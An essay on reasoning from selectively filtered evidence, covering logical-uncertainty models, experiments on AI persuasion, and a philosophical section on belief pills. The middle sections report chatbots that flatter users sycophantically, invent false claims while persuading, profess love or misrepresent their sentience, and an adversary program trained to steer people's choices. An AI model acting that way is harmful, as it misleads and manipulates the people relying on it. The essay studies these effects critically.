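Suppose x and not-x each have a 10% chance in the lottery, and eight unrelated sentences and their negations have a 5% chance each. (This ignores the small chances of all other sentences.) She starts with a credence of 0.5 in x. The troll then announces that x implies each of the eight sentences. Ordinary updating would halve her odds on x eight times, leaving her credence at 0.4%. With Eisenstat's method, she considers how the lottery might continue. The announcements still count against x, because x is false if the speaker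 picks the negation of any of the eight sentences. But he may pick x first, so her credence falls only to about 18%, and it can never fall below 10%.

Her credences also converge, and their limits depend only on which sentences she eventually hears, not on their order. If she eventually hears every theorem of arithmetic, these limits are consistent with arithmetic. She can compute her credence at any stage as accurately as she likes in a finite time.

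The bounds are much weaker for most sentences than for x in the example. To keep her credence in a sentence between 1% and 99%, she has to give at least a 1% chance in the lottery to the sentence and 1% to its negation. The chances can't add up to more than 1, so she can do this for at most 50 such pairs. Infinitely many other sentences have bounds so close to 0 and 1 that a troll can still move her credence across nearly the whole range. She can protect the sentences she cares about most if she knows in advance which ones they are.

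Eisenstat's method also prevents her from learning much. Suppose a complicated program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for each of the first thousand inputs. Most people would expect one of those three outputs for the next input. She doesn't, because she thinks the speaker picks each sentence by the same lottery regardless of what came before, apart from avoiding contradictions. She would only expect it if he announced the general rule. For the same reason, she never realises she is dealing with a troll. Even after a hundred announcements that count against x, she thinks the next one will come from the original lottery.

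Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, tried to make her better at learning. She keeps a pool of possible rules, each a small program that accepts or rejects a list of sentences within a time limit. She drops any rule that conflicts with the theorems so far, and the surviving rules influence what she expects next. True rules should survive forever and gain influence as false ones fail. Appel argues for some of this only informally and points out gaps. One is that a rule can work for a long time and then reject both a sentence and its negation. If she allows for this, she will expect the rule to stop applying eventually, even if it never does.

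### When the listener trusts the speaker

Demski returned to the problem in 2020 in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, and found a reason why it may be impossible to improve Eisenstat's method in the way one would like. He states the result as a theorem, with an informal proof. A listener hears a series of claims from a speaker and updates by Bayes' rule. Demski proves that she can't meet all of these conditions at once:

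- She has rich hypotheses about the speaker. For any list of claims that a computer could generate, she gives some probability to his working through that list.
- She believes he is honest. If he claims something, she is certain that it is true, though he may choose what to claim.
- Her beliefs are minimally consistent, meaning that her credences in a sentence and its negation never add up to more than 1.
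- Her credences are computable.

Suppose she meets the first three. One of her hypotheses is that the speaker is slowly listing all the theorems of arithmetic and nothing else. She may give it only 1% at first. But if he keeps announcing exactly the theorems it predicts, it predicts better than its rivals, and after enough announcements her credence in it might reach 60%. The hypothesis implies that he will eventually announce every theorem, so she is at least 60% sure that he will announce any given theorem he hasn't announced yet. Since she believes whatever he claims, she must already give that theorem at least 60% and its negation at most 40%. A program that computed her credences could therefore separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones by checking whether her credence in each is above 50%. No program can separate them, so her credences aren't computable.

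The speaker in this proof doesn't need to be clever or hard to predict. He can work so slowly that the mathematician always knows what he will say next. She has difficulty working out what he will say eventually, which matters because her credence in a theorem depends on whether it is anywhere on his list.

If a hypothesis implies that he will announce a certain sentence, her credence in that announcement must already be at least as high as her credence in the hypothesis, even if she hasn't yet worked out the implication. So Bayes' rule doesn't allow her to be fairly sure that he is listing theorems but unsure which sentences are theorems.

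Demski argues that the result doesn't depend on an unrealistic degree of trust, because the listener only has to think perfect honesty possible. If she gives it any probability at all, her credences conditional on the speaker's honesty will be uncomputable, which is nearly as bad. She could avoid the problem by insisting that no observation is perfectly reliable, so that even an honest speaker's claims never make her certain. Demski doesn't find this appealing, but admits he has no strong argument against it.

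Demski thinks the underlying difficulty is general, and not limited to speakers who recite theorems. He uses theorems only to prove the result, and assumes almost nothing about logic beyond the fact that a sentence and its negation can't both be true. A listener may find it easy to predict a speaker's next remark but extremely hard to work out what he will eventually say, which she would need to know to judge his claims properly. Even if she considers only much simpler speakers, for whom her credences are computable, computing them may take far too long.

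*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* (2023) describes a more everyday case, in which a reader follows many news sources in two political camps. Each camp includes some reliable sources that report accurately but selectively, and she doesn't know which they are. If one camp persuades her, she will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable. Her judgement of who is reliable therefore depends on her judgement of what happened, and vice versa. Even if each source were simply reliable or unreliable, 30 sources would give her about a billion combinations to weigh.

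Eisenstat's mathematician avoids the contradiction by giving up rich hypotheses, since she can imagine only one kind of speaker. A reasoner who wants to keep learning patterns has to give up something else. In logical induction, the reasoner gives up exact consistency, and the only requirement is that nobody can make unlimited money from the reasoner's mistakes.

### Betting against a mathematician

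Philosophers have long used bets to show what is wrong with inconsistent credences. Suppose the mathematician is 60% sure that the 87,653rd digit of π is even and 60% sure that it is odd. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is even, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it is odd. If a bookmaker sells her both, she pays $1.20 and gets back $1, whatever the digit is. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

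An agent whose credences obey the laws of probability is safe from Dutch books, but the usual definition is too strict for anyone with limited time. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can sell her the losing ticket for 50 cents, and he is also certain to win. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that the bookmaker only needs to know one logical fact that she doesn't. Only a logically omniscient agent could be safe from every such bookmaker.

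Garrabrant and colleagues therefore weaken the requirement. They treat a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy or sell shares at her current credence. Each day, a process such as a community of mathematicians releases more theorems, the reasoner updates her prices, and traders place orders.

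A trader exploits her if he can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if she prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, he can buy one share every day. Once somebody proves the sentence, he gains 50 cents a day without further risk. He can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose arithmetic proves that at least one of two sentences is true but doesn't settle which. If he buys ten shares in one at 20 cents and ten in the other at 30 cents, he pays $5 for shares worth at least $10.

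A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit her. A trader is efficient if he can work out his strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that this standard of efficiency isn't crucial to the definition.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this condition, whatever computable process releases the theorems. The program combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them every day, and looks for prices at which this trader would neither buy nor sell. Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. An example is the sentence "The price of this sentence is below 50 cents." It is true if its price is below 50 cents, so everyone should buy, and false otherwise, so everyone should sell. Garrabrant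 and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so that a trader who switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between.

If a mathematician is a logical inductor, her credence in every sentence converges, whatever order the theorems arrive in. Suppose a troll could keep moving her credence in x between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. A trader could buy a share each time the price fell to 20 cents and sell it at 80 cents, making 60 cents on every swing. This simple, efficient strategy would make unlimited profits, so she couldn't be a logical inductor. Her credence in an undecidable sentence also stays away from 0 and 1 in the limit, by a margin that depends on the sentence's complexity, so the troll's theorems can't leave her certain about it.

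Unlike Eisenstat's mathematician, she also learns patterns. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, she comes to expect this for each new input, even if there is no general proof and running the program would take far longer than she has. Garrabrant and colleagues compare her to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many results without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. In the analogy, Hardy checks enough of Ramanujan's claims to start trusting those he can't yet check. When she can find no pattern in a group of sentences, she learns how often such sentences are true. If remote digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem, she will give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given one is a 7 until someone computes it.

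These guarantees are about the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues give no useful limit on how long they take to hold. If someone replaced her prices for the first million days with nonsense, she would still be a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days can't give a trader unlimited profits. The definition also allows a troll to swing her credence a thousand times, which costs her about $600 in the example above. It doesn't guarantee that her credence in any particular sentence is sensible on any particular day.

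The definition also protects her only from efficient traders. A trader with enough computing power to find remote digits of π before she does could buy the right shares at 10 cents and make 90 cents on each. Her credences become consistent only in the limit. On a given day, her credences in a sentence and its negation may add up to more or less than 1, which is how she escapes the contradiction in Demski's theorem about honest speakers.

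The mathematician doesn't update on proofs by Bayes' rule, which may be a drawback. Demski had earlier argued that a reasoner who revises her mathematical beliefs in any other way would want to change her method. Before she sees a proof, her credences imply that Bayes' rule is the best way to respond to it. A mathematician might therefore switch to Bayes' rule and make herself more trollable on purpose, because she expects to do better with it if nobody is trolling her.

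### Choosing what to prove next

Demski worries less about outsiders than about how a reasoner can mislead herself. A mathematician chooses what to try to prove next, and a poor choice can affect her credences just as a troll would. Suppose she dislikes x and spends a year deriving strange consequences from it. Every theorem she proves is true, and each one lowers her credence in x. If she had spent the year deriving strange consequences from not-x, she might have ended up nearly certain of x.

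He asks whether there are principles for choosing which proofs to look at, so that a reasoner doesn't mislead herself. The two later methods, Eisenstat's mathematician and the logical inductor, don't supply any. Both eventually recover from a bad order, but they process theorems in whatever order they arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues list as a shortcoming that their algorithm doesn't "think about what to think about".

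In the worked example, the mathematician could have protected herself by checking, whenever she found that x implies some surprising t, whether not-x implies it too. The proof that x implies t lowers her credence in x from 0.8 to 0.67, and the proof that not-x implies t raises it back to 0.8, because together they prove t. This won't always cancel the effect, since she may think t more likely if x is false, in which case t is itself evidence against x. Sometimes the second proof doesn't exist. Nobody can derive the Banach–Tarski paradox from the usual axioms of set theory without some form of the axiom of choice, so a mathematician who became less sure of the axiom when she heard about the paradox has no second proof to restore her confidence.

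## People in conversation with persuasive chatbots

A program could compute the mathematician's credences, so the troll could search for theorems she doubted. Nobody can compute a real person's credences, but a sender can record many people's responses, train a program to predict the next person's response, and then do whatever the program predicts will work.

### A program trained to steer choices

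In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained programs to steer people's choices in three simple games. For each game, they first trained a neural network to predict a player's next move, using records of people playing without any steering. They then used this network as a simulated player to train a second program, the adversary. The adversary scored points whenever the simulated player did what the researchers wanted, so it learned by trial and error how to bring about that behaviour. Finally, new participants played against the adversary.

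In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. Its task was to make players prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so neither was better overall. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

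The adversary could do this because players saw only the result for the square they chose. It rewarded the target when a player was likely to choose it and used up the other square's rewards when she was unlikely to choose that one. In one simulation, the player usually returned to the target after the other square gave her nothing, and the adversary put a reward on the other square on the turn when she returned. Every smiley face was genuine, but the adversary influenced which ones a player saw, so they were filtered evidence about which square had more rewards.

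This kind of manipulation only works if the sender has the right model of the receiver. When Dezfouli and colleagues used an adversary trained on human behaviour against a standard learning algorithm, it got the algorithm to choose the target only 55% of the time. An adversary trained on that algorithm got simulated humans to choose the target only 58% of the time.

The effect was smaller in an attention game, where players had to press a key for a common shape and not press it for a rare one. The adversary could only decide when the rare shapes appeared, and it had no information about players' performance. The 139 players who faced it made an average of 11.7 errors over 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

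In the last game, an investor received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could pass any part of it to a trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount passed, and the trustee chose how much to return. An adversary that played the trustee and aimed to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, produced a smaller gap in earnings than the random trustee did.

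These experiments measured people's choices, not their beliefs, so a player may have kept choosing the target out of habit. Someone who sees only her own results would also find it hard to notice anything wrong. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, proposes an audit to detect whether systems that control rewards are covertly steering their users.

### Political arguments from a chatbot

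Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured beliefs directly and let the sender use unrestricted language. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The 707 issues were balanced between left and right. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

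The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, about two fifths of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.

The researchers varied several features to find out what made a model persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
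|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power used in training | 1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Selecting each reply by its predicted effect (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.4 |

The third change works much like Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary. The researchers used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to train a program to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made an open-source model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It helped commercial models less, adding about 0.6 points on average.

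The small effect of information about the listener is surprising, because many people worry that AI will tailor propaganda to each individual. The small effect suggests that an argument that persuades one person tends to persuade others too.

Factual claims seem to persuade people most. The model was less persuasive when told to use moral appeals or the listening techniques of door-to-door campaigners than when simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

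Many of the claims were false. The fact-checking program rated 81% as accurate overall, but the newer GPT-4o's rate fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to concentrate on facts. With those instructions, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, nine or ten of them false. Selecting replies by their predicted effect also reduced accuracy by about two percentage points, although nobody had asked for false claims.

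The falsehoods may have been a side effect rather than the cause of the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 supporting facts may run out of true ones it can recall. If so, a chatbot that could find enough true facts might persuade people just as well, and checking each fact wouldn't protect them.

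### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled debaters and canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in each group won prizes of up to £1,000. Listeners didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

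The AI systems moved listeners by about 13 points, compared with a chat about something non-political. All the human groups did worse:

| Persuaders | Movement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

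No individual's estimated effect was clearly above the AI average. The researchers also gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have said in their place. They then made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness improved by only 1 point, which could have been chance.

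The AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, whereas the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. With these limits, the AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why the number of claims matters, but they can't distinguish between them with their data. Each claim may add a little evidence. More claims may also make the listener more likely to hear the one argument that appeals to her. Or she may treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. She would then be making Claire's mistake with the recruiter, since an AI can find 37 supporting claims for either side of most questions.

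She also has little time to check them. In a typical 14-minute conversation, 37 claims come to one every 23 seconds, including the time she spends typing. Listeners in these experiments were poor at telling true claims from false ones. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims they heard (a correlation of 0.05).

To test whether AI could also change what people did, the researchers offered listeners a £1 bonus and let them give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the non-political chat, 18 canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

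Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, 2,782 of the listeners rated the issues again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. Among listeners who received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had detectably increased the share they gave.

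### Using the same method to correct beliefs

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand used chatbot conversations to weaken false beliefs in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A chatbot then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. This suggests that even people with firmly held and unusual beliefs will respond to facts that address their reasons.

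But the method doesn't depend on the chatbot being right. In 2026, Costello and other colleagues reported that chatbots can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. In the earlier study, the chatbot was instructed to argue against whatever theory a participant named, so she could learn only from how good a case it made, as with the clever arguer and the diamond.

### Sycophancy as selection by approval

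In all these experiments, the sender had a conclusion in mind. A chatbot can also mislead someone when nobody is trying to lead her to a particular conclusion. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings of their replies, and users tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. This produces sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic chatbot's selection rule is to give the reply the user is most likely to approve of, so her own opinion determines which evidence she gets.

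*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how a chatbot that chooses examples to fit what a user says can mislead her even if she has no bias of her own. Suppose a hidden rule picks whole numbers from 1 to 100, and she thinks it is equally likely to allow any number or only even ones. She mentions the second possibility and asks a chatbot for examples. It gives her ten even numbers, to fit what she said. If the examples had come from the rule itself, ten even numbers would be 1,024 times more likely under "only even numbers" than under "any number", and she would be right to be 99.9% sure that the rule allows only even numbers. But the chatbot would have given her even numbers under either rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should still think each rule is 50% likely.

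A user can correct this mistake by asking for numbers that would break her rule. The mistake becomes more serious when she keeps coming back, because each reply affects her opinion, which determines the next reply.

### Delusional spirals

In early 2025, an accountant called Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe his case in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) and say that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 like it. They ask whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly.

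In their model, a user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which they are. Her credence that they are safe starts at 50%. In each round she gives an opinion, which is "safe" with a probability equal to her credence. The chatbot then sees two new facts, each of which favours the true answer 60% of the time and the false one 40%. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever most supports the opinion she has just given, even if it has to invent it. She assumes that every reply comes from an impartial chatbot and updates by Bayes' rule. A spiral is "catastrophic" if she becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds.

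Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They became significantly more common when just 10% of replies were sycophantic, and when every reply was, half the conversations ended in a catastrophic spiral. A chatbot that invented claims at random also caused some spirals, but fewer, so sycophancy did harm beyond the effect of false claims alone.

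Her reasoning is ideal only in that she makes no calculation errors. She has the wrong selection rule, as Claire did.

### Truthful chatbots and warned users

One obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from inventing things. Chandra and colleagues found that this reduces the number of spirals but doesn't eliminate them, because the chatbot can still choose which of the two true facts to report. If she says "safe", it can report a fact in favour of safety unless both facts point the other way, which happens 16% of the time. If she says "dangerous", it has to report a fact in favour of safety only when both facts point that way, which happens 36% of the time. The chance that its next reply supports the truth therefore depends on what she already believes:

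| Her credence in the truth | Impartial chatbot | Truthful chatbot that always flatters |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 79% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 29% | 60% | 50% |
| 10% | 60% | 41% |

Flattery helps her when she is mostly right. But once her credence in the truth falls below about 29%, the next reply is more likely to mislead her than to correct her. She can fall below that level by bad luck, after only three more misleading replies than accurate ones. In a long enough conversation, she becomes 99% sure of the false answer about 15% of the time, compared with less than 1% with an impartial chatbot. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) describes a similar tipping point in a different model, where sycophantic feedback strengthens a user's initial view once it passes a critical level.

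In this model, a user can protect herself by hiding what she thinks. If she tosses a coin to choose which opinion to give each time, a chatbot that flatters her using only true facts supports the truth exactly 60% of the time, like an impartial chatbot. This doesn't work with a chatbot that invents facts, because its replies would match the coin toss and she would learn nothing from them.

She can also learn a lot from a truthful chatbot that flatters her, if she knows it is a flatterer. When it agrees with her, the likelihood ratio in favour of her opinion is 0.84/0.64, or about 1.3, compared with 1.5 for an impartial chatbot. When it disagrees with her, the ratio against her opinion is 0.36/0.16, or 2.25, because it disagrees only when it has nothing agreeable to report.

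Most users don't know how sycophantic their chatbot is, so Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who has only been warned that some replies may be flattery. At first she considers every share of flattery from 0 to 100% equally likely, then she works out the share and the answer together. Spirals became much rarer but didn't disappear. When a chatbot could invent facts and 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, she noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth misled her more often than one that invented facts, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

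Conservation of expected evidence limits how often a warned user can be misled. Her beliefs about how the chatbot behaves are accurate, so when she first becomes 99% sure of an answer, she is right at least 99% of the time. Since the two answers start out equally likely, she becomes that sure of the false one in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered. The rate can be higher at a particular level. Without the warning, a truthful flatterer would eventually mislead her about 15% of the time.

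I take this to mean that the warning removes most of the risk in the model, though Chandra and colleagues put more weight on the risk that remains. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. They also note that real users may not reason like the warned user in the model. Torres kept believing his chatbot even after he came to suspect that it was flattering him.

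Records of real conversations support the idea of a feedback loop between users and chatbots. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses nearly 400,000 messages from chats that involved delusions. About 15% of the users' messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 29% of the chatbots' messages. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the messages much better than one in which the chatbots had no influence on the users. The analysis can't show whether the same people would have become deluded without a chatbot.

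*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines chats from people who said a chatbot had harmed them. In every person's chats, chatbots professed romantic love or close friendship and misrepresented their own sentience or abilities. People's attachment to a chatbot may have influenced them as much as any evidence it offered, but Chandra and colleagues' model doesn't include attachment. Because the study selected people who reported harm, we can't use their chats to estimate how common such harm is.

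Developers can change how a chatbot responds to such users. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of OpenAI's models, one grader described a GPT-4o conversation as full of reinforcement and escalation, while another wrote that GPT-5 had calmed the user's more delusional impulses. But one grader noticed that although GPT-5 consistently challenged false claims, it still often began with a remark that seemed to endorse them.

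### Are people this easy to persuade?

Some researchers think people are much harder to fool than these results suggest. Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that humans have evolved ways of guarding against misinformation from others. If listeners believed everything they heard, speakers would exploit them until they no longer benefited from listening, and communication would break down. Listeners therefore judge whether a speaker is competent and honest, and check the speaker's claims against their own beliefs. Mercier argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that propaganda and advertising mostly fail for this reason, at least when they go against what people already think.

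Evidence from political campaigns supports their view. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments on political advertisements and found small effects whatever the message, sender or audience. Chatbots also seem to affect votes less than opinions about policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

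The chatbot experiments suggest where vigilance is weak, though they don't refute the theory of vigilance. Listeners had no history with their partner from which to judge its honesty. They could compare its claims with what they already knew, but most people know little about most policies. The AI's lead was larger among listeners who knew less about the issue.

A chatbot can also change someone's mind without manipulating her. A listener who hears 37 relevant facts, most of them true, ought to change her mind somewhat. These experiments can't show whether 13 points was too much, because nobody has worked out how far an ideal reasoner would have moved. Researchers could get closer to an answer by telling listeners how the chatbot chose its replies and seeing whether they changed their minds back. In earlier research, labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive, but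 such a label identifies only the message's source, not how it was selected.

Surveys with paid participants are also limited by how much they differ from ordinary life. In the 2026 experiments, people earned about £12 an hour to read and answer a stranger's political arguments, often for a quarter of an hour. Outside a survey, many would never start such a conversation or would leave after the first long message. They would also hear from the other side, from friends and from the news, whereas each experimental conversation presented only one side. Giving away part of a £1 bonus they had just received was also a much smaller decision than making a monthly donation or voting.

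Hackenburg and colleagues argue that participants weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since some of the chatbots' persuasive effect remained months later. They think its practical importance will depend largely on how often people talk to chatbots, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would keep renewing the effect.

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, by choice and without pay. Most of them aren't talking to one instructed to change their politics, so the political experiments provide little direct evidence about them. But chatbots can be sycophantic without such instructions, and the people whose chats ended in delusion had kept the conversation going themselves.

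## A pill that installs a belief

Someone misled by a chatbot can reread the conversation and look for what it left out, but a person whose belief came from a pill has nothing to reread. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce imagines one pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo and another that makes them believe he lost. Suppose a woman has always happily believed that Napoleon lost, and then discovers that someone once slipped her the pill that causes this belief.

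Joyce thinks the discovery should shake the believer's confidence. The pill would have convinced her whatever had happened at Waterloo, so her conviction is no evidence about the battle. The discovery doesn't show that her belief is false, though, and Napoleon did lose.

This verdict depends on who gave her the pill. A prankster might have picked one of the two at random, but a history teacher might have picked the one she thought was true.

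### How likely was the pill if the belief is true?

The woman can treat the fact that someone installed her belief as one more piece of evidence, and update on it by Bayes' rule:

new odds = prior odds × P(installed | true) / P(installed | false)

The prior here is the credence that her other evidence supports, leaving out the conviction itself. Suppose the pill convinced her that an ancestor of hers fought at Waterloo, and that her family papers alone would justify a credence of 0.2, or odds of 1/4. Three kinds of people might have given her the pill:

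| Who chose the belief | Chance of installing it if true | Chance of installing it if false | Her credence should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dealer in old medals, who doesn't care whether it is true | 40% | 40% | 0.20 |
| A genealogist who favours truths | 60% | 20% | 0.43 |
| An enemy who wants her to make false boasts | 20% | 60% | 0.08 |

The dealer's pill leaves her odds at 1/4. The genealogist was three times as likely to install the belief if it was true, so her odds rise to 3/4. The enemy was three times as likely to install it if it was false, so her odds fall to 1/12.

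To produce a high ratio, the selector must both mean well and know the answer. If a genealogist always installs whatever she thinks is true, but is right only three times in four, the ratio is 75/25, or 3. If she is guessing, the ratio is 1, the same as the dealer's.

If the woman initially thinks the dealer, the genealogist and the enemy are equally likely to have given her the pill, her credence in the installed belief should be 0.2. Averaging the three credences in the table gives 0.24, which is too high because it treats the three as still equally likely. The belief was improbable to begin with, and the enemy is the most likely of the three to install improbable beliefs, so her credence that he was responsible should rise from 33% to 43%.

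She can also look for new evidence. If she finds her ancestor's name on a regiment's muster roll, and such an entry is nine times as likely if he fought as if he didn't, then even with the dealer's pill her credence should rise from 0.2 to 0.69. But the evidence has to be something the pill hasn't affected. A vague memory of her grandmother talking about Waterloo is weak evidence if she only began to remember it that way after she took the pill.

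### When an origin counts against a belief

Joyce used the pill as an analogy for morality. He thinks humans evolved the capacity for moral judgement because it helped them cooperate, and that we can explain this without assuming that any moral judgement is true. He concludes that we have no grounds for our moral beliefs, just as the woman has none for hers. Philosophers call this a debunking argument.

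Sinclair (2018), in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, replies that an explanation of a belief can leave out its truth without showing that the belief is unreliable. We can explain why people expect the sun to rise tomorrow without mentioning tomorrow's sunrise, but they are still justified in expecting it. Suppose someone judges that it is wrong for Jones to torture a person, partly because the torture causes unwanted agony. We can explain this judgement by evolution and the agony, without mentioning wrongness. But if the agony makes the act wrong, the judgement still depends on the facts that make the act wrong. Had the act not been wrong, there would have been no such agony, and nobody would have made the judgement.

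In terms of the ratio, a debunker has to show that people would be about as likely to hold a belief if it were false as if it were true. Joyce can say this about a pill that someone chose at random. It is harder to say about moral beliefs, because whether it holds depends on which acts are wrong. Sinclair assumes that some acts are wrong, and thinks this is fair because the debunker has the burden of proof. Someone who doubts all moral beliefs won't grant the assumption.

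Most beliefs have more ordinary causes than pills. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard in 1961, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from those whose truth depends on how the world is. Harvard-trained philosophers tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

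Some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who believes that Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses causes that have no bearing on whether the belief is true. Almost everyone's beliefs have some causes of this kind, so if such causes always undermined a belief, we would have to give up nearly everything we think.

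One response is that learning what caused a belief never gives someone reason to doubt it. Ronald Dworkin held that someone with good reasons for a belief can count himself lucky that his upbringing led him to it. Vavova objects that this would allow people to ignore even the most damning evidence of error. If someone learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine, she should doubt it, just as she should if she reads in an atlas that the capital is Augusta.

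Vavova's main example is an experiment in which people watch a short video and then read data about pet therapy for elderly patients. One participant is convinced by the data and buys her grandmother a dog. She then learns that half the participants saw hidden images in the video that primed them to find the data convincing. She can't reassure herself by thinking that pet therapy works and that she was lucky enough to recognize this, because her reading of the data is in doubt.

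She also shouldn't ignore the data completely. Suppose she started with a credence of 0.5 that pet therapy works. Someone who wasn't primed would find the data this convincing 80% of the time if the therapy works and 20% of the time if it doesn't, while someone who was primed always would. Before she hears about the priming, her credence should be 0.8. Once she learns she had a 50% chance of being primed, the two likelihoods become 90% and 60%, so her credence should fall to 0.6. It would be 0.66 if the chance were 30%, and 0.55 if it were 70%.

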